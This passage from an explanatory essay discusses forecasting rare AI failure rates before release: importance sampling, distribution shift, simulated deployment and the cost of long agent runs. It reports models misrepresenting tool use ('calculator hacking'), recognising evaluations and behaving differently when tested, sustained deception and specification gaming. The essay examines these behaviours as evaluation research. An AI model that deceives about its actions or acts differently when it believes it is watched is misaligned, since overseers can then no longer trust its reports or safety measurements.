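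Most of the tests also used the probability of one exact sentence as a stand-in for the probability of a harmful answer, because computing it takes only one pass through the model. In a smaller test with repeated sampling, the forecasts were correct in 75 per cent of cases about whether the worst query would fail more than half the time.

Angell and colleagues later replaced the stand-in with importance sampling. They had another model write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, estimated the risk from 30 per cent of the 7,725 paraphrases, and predicted the worst cases among the rest. The predictions were close, which is encouraging, but the test was rather easy. The second group was only about twice as large as the first, and nearly every request had paraphrases in both groups if they split the paraphrases at random regardless of the original request, as the description suggests.

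The probability of a harmful answer can depend heavily on how a request is worded. In the same data, Phi-4's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer was about one in a million for one request and 19 per cent for a paraphrase of it. A developer who tested only the first wording would have had little reason to suspect the higher risk.

### When ordinary use differs from the test

Every method so far assumes that the tested queries come from the same distribution as the later ones, or at least from a known one. Concentration bounds also apply only to the distribution that was sampled. Suppose that 1 per cent of real conversations are of a kind that no test included, and that the agent fails in 5 per cent of those. Its overall failure rate is then at least 5 in 10,000, but 20,000 tests without a failure would have put the upper limit at 1.5 in 10,000. Another million tests of the same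 kind without a failure would push that limit even further below the true rate.

The obvious remedy is to test on real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues do this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They take users' conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and have the new model write the next reply. Automated graders count the failures in these replies, and again in real use after the release.

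OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) summarizes a study of forecasts for 20 kinds of failure in several releases of the GPT-5 series. Half of the forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the later rate. For GPT-5.4, though, the forecasts were on average no better than assuming that the rates would stay the same as in the previous model. They were better than that assumption for 8 of the 11 kinds of failure whose rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, which are the ones a developer most needs to predict.

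The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large. If the forecast were based on five cases in 300,000 conversations, for example, the upper end of its 95 per cent interval would be about 4 per 100,000.

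Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real service, such as how the tools behaved. Differences in what users asked mattered less. They calculate that the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 if the simulation had reproduced the service perfectly. But they studied successive versions of one chatbot, and they caution that their results aren't evidence about a model with substantially new abilities. A council that puts an AI agent in charge of taxes for the first time also has no earlier deployment to replay.

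Replaying conversations can also miss rare failures. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

### When the model recognises the test

A model may also behave differently because it can tell that it is being tested, an ability called *evaluation awareness*. Suppose an agent fails on 1 per cent of the tasks it takes to be real and on none of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 99 per cent of tests, its measured failure rate is 1 in 10,000. If it mistakes 5 per cent of real tasks for tests, its failure rate in use is 95 in 10,000. More test runs would make the measured rate more precise without bringing it closer to the rate in use.

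Those recognition rates aren't far-fetched. Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways:

| Measure | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A second copy of the model, asked directly, classifies the run as a test | 98.9% to 100% | 5.38% |
| The model's written reasoning mentions a test of its alignment | 1.2% to 26.8% | 0.018% |
| The reasoning considers how others oversee or grade it | 0.84% to 76% | 0.12% |

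The second row covers only tests of alignment. Replayed conversations were much closer to real ones. They differed from real conversations by a factor of at most 2.6 on all three measures, and 5.1 per cent of them were classified as tests.

The first row shows that the model can tell the difference when asked, but not that it had noticed while doing the task. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) separates recognising a test, saying so, and acting on it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that developers usually report whether models say so, by having another model search the written reasoning. This method misses models that recognise a test without mentioning it. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found extremely few explicit mentions in its own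 tests but says models were probably sometimes aware without revealing it.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence mixed on whether awareness of being tested changes behaviour much. One study it cites found that stated awareness had little effect on the answers of openly available reasoning models. Another found that it made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests in a safety test. In a third, models scored as safer after training on documents about how evaluations work, even though they never mentioned being tested. This last result is a reason for caution, because searching the models' written reasoning would not have revealed a problem.

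The effect could also go the other way, since an agent that believes it is in a fictional exercise may do things it would avoid if it thought real people were involved. AISI can't yet say when the agents in its 122 runs understood that their actions were real, and describes its evidence so far as mixed. The measured rate could therefore be too high or too low for agents that know they are acting in the real world, and a wider interval wouldn't correct for this.

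### The cost of longer runs

The limit of 3/n depends on the number of runs, not their length, but longer runs take more machine time. Generating 20,000 chatbot replies at one minute each takes two weeks of machine time, while running 20,000 agent tasks at eight hours each takes 18 years. Splitting the runs across many machines gets them done sooner but doesn't lower the total cost.

A longer run offers more opportunities to fail. If the risk of failure is one in 100,000 at each step, about one in 200 runs of 500 steps will fail. If every step carried the same independent risk, testers would learn as much from a few long runs as from many short ones with the same total number of steps. But some failures, like the sustained deception in AISI's test, develop only over many steps, and short runs would miss them.

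Realistic long runs are also harder to set up. OpenAI notes that one agent's run can depend on hundreds of tool calls, the state of a code repository and network responses. Letting an untested agent use the real tools could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model imitate the tools, which adds computation. At first, a model comparing simulated runs with real ones picked the simulated run as the real one only 11.6 per cent of the time. This rose to 49.5 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, after they gave the imitating model the original run, the matching code, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services.

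Importance sampling also becomes less efficient as runs get longer. Angell and colleagues give a formula for conversations with several turns, which multiplies the weights of all the replies, but they tested only single replies. If the average squared weight of one reply is 1.1, the average squared weight of a run of a hundred independent replies is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 14,000. A few runs with very large weights can then dominate the estimate.

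A single run of an agent that sets taxes could last decades, because the effects of a tax take years to appear. The council would have to run the agent in a simulated town. Simulating 20,000 runs of fifty years each could take little compute, but the estimated failure rate would be no more accurate than the world model used to simulate the town.
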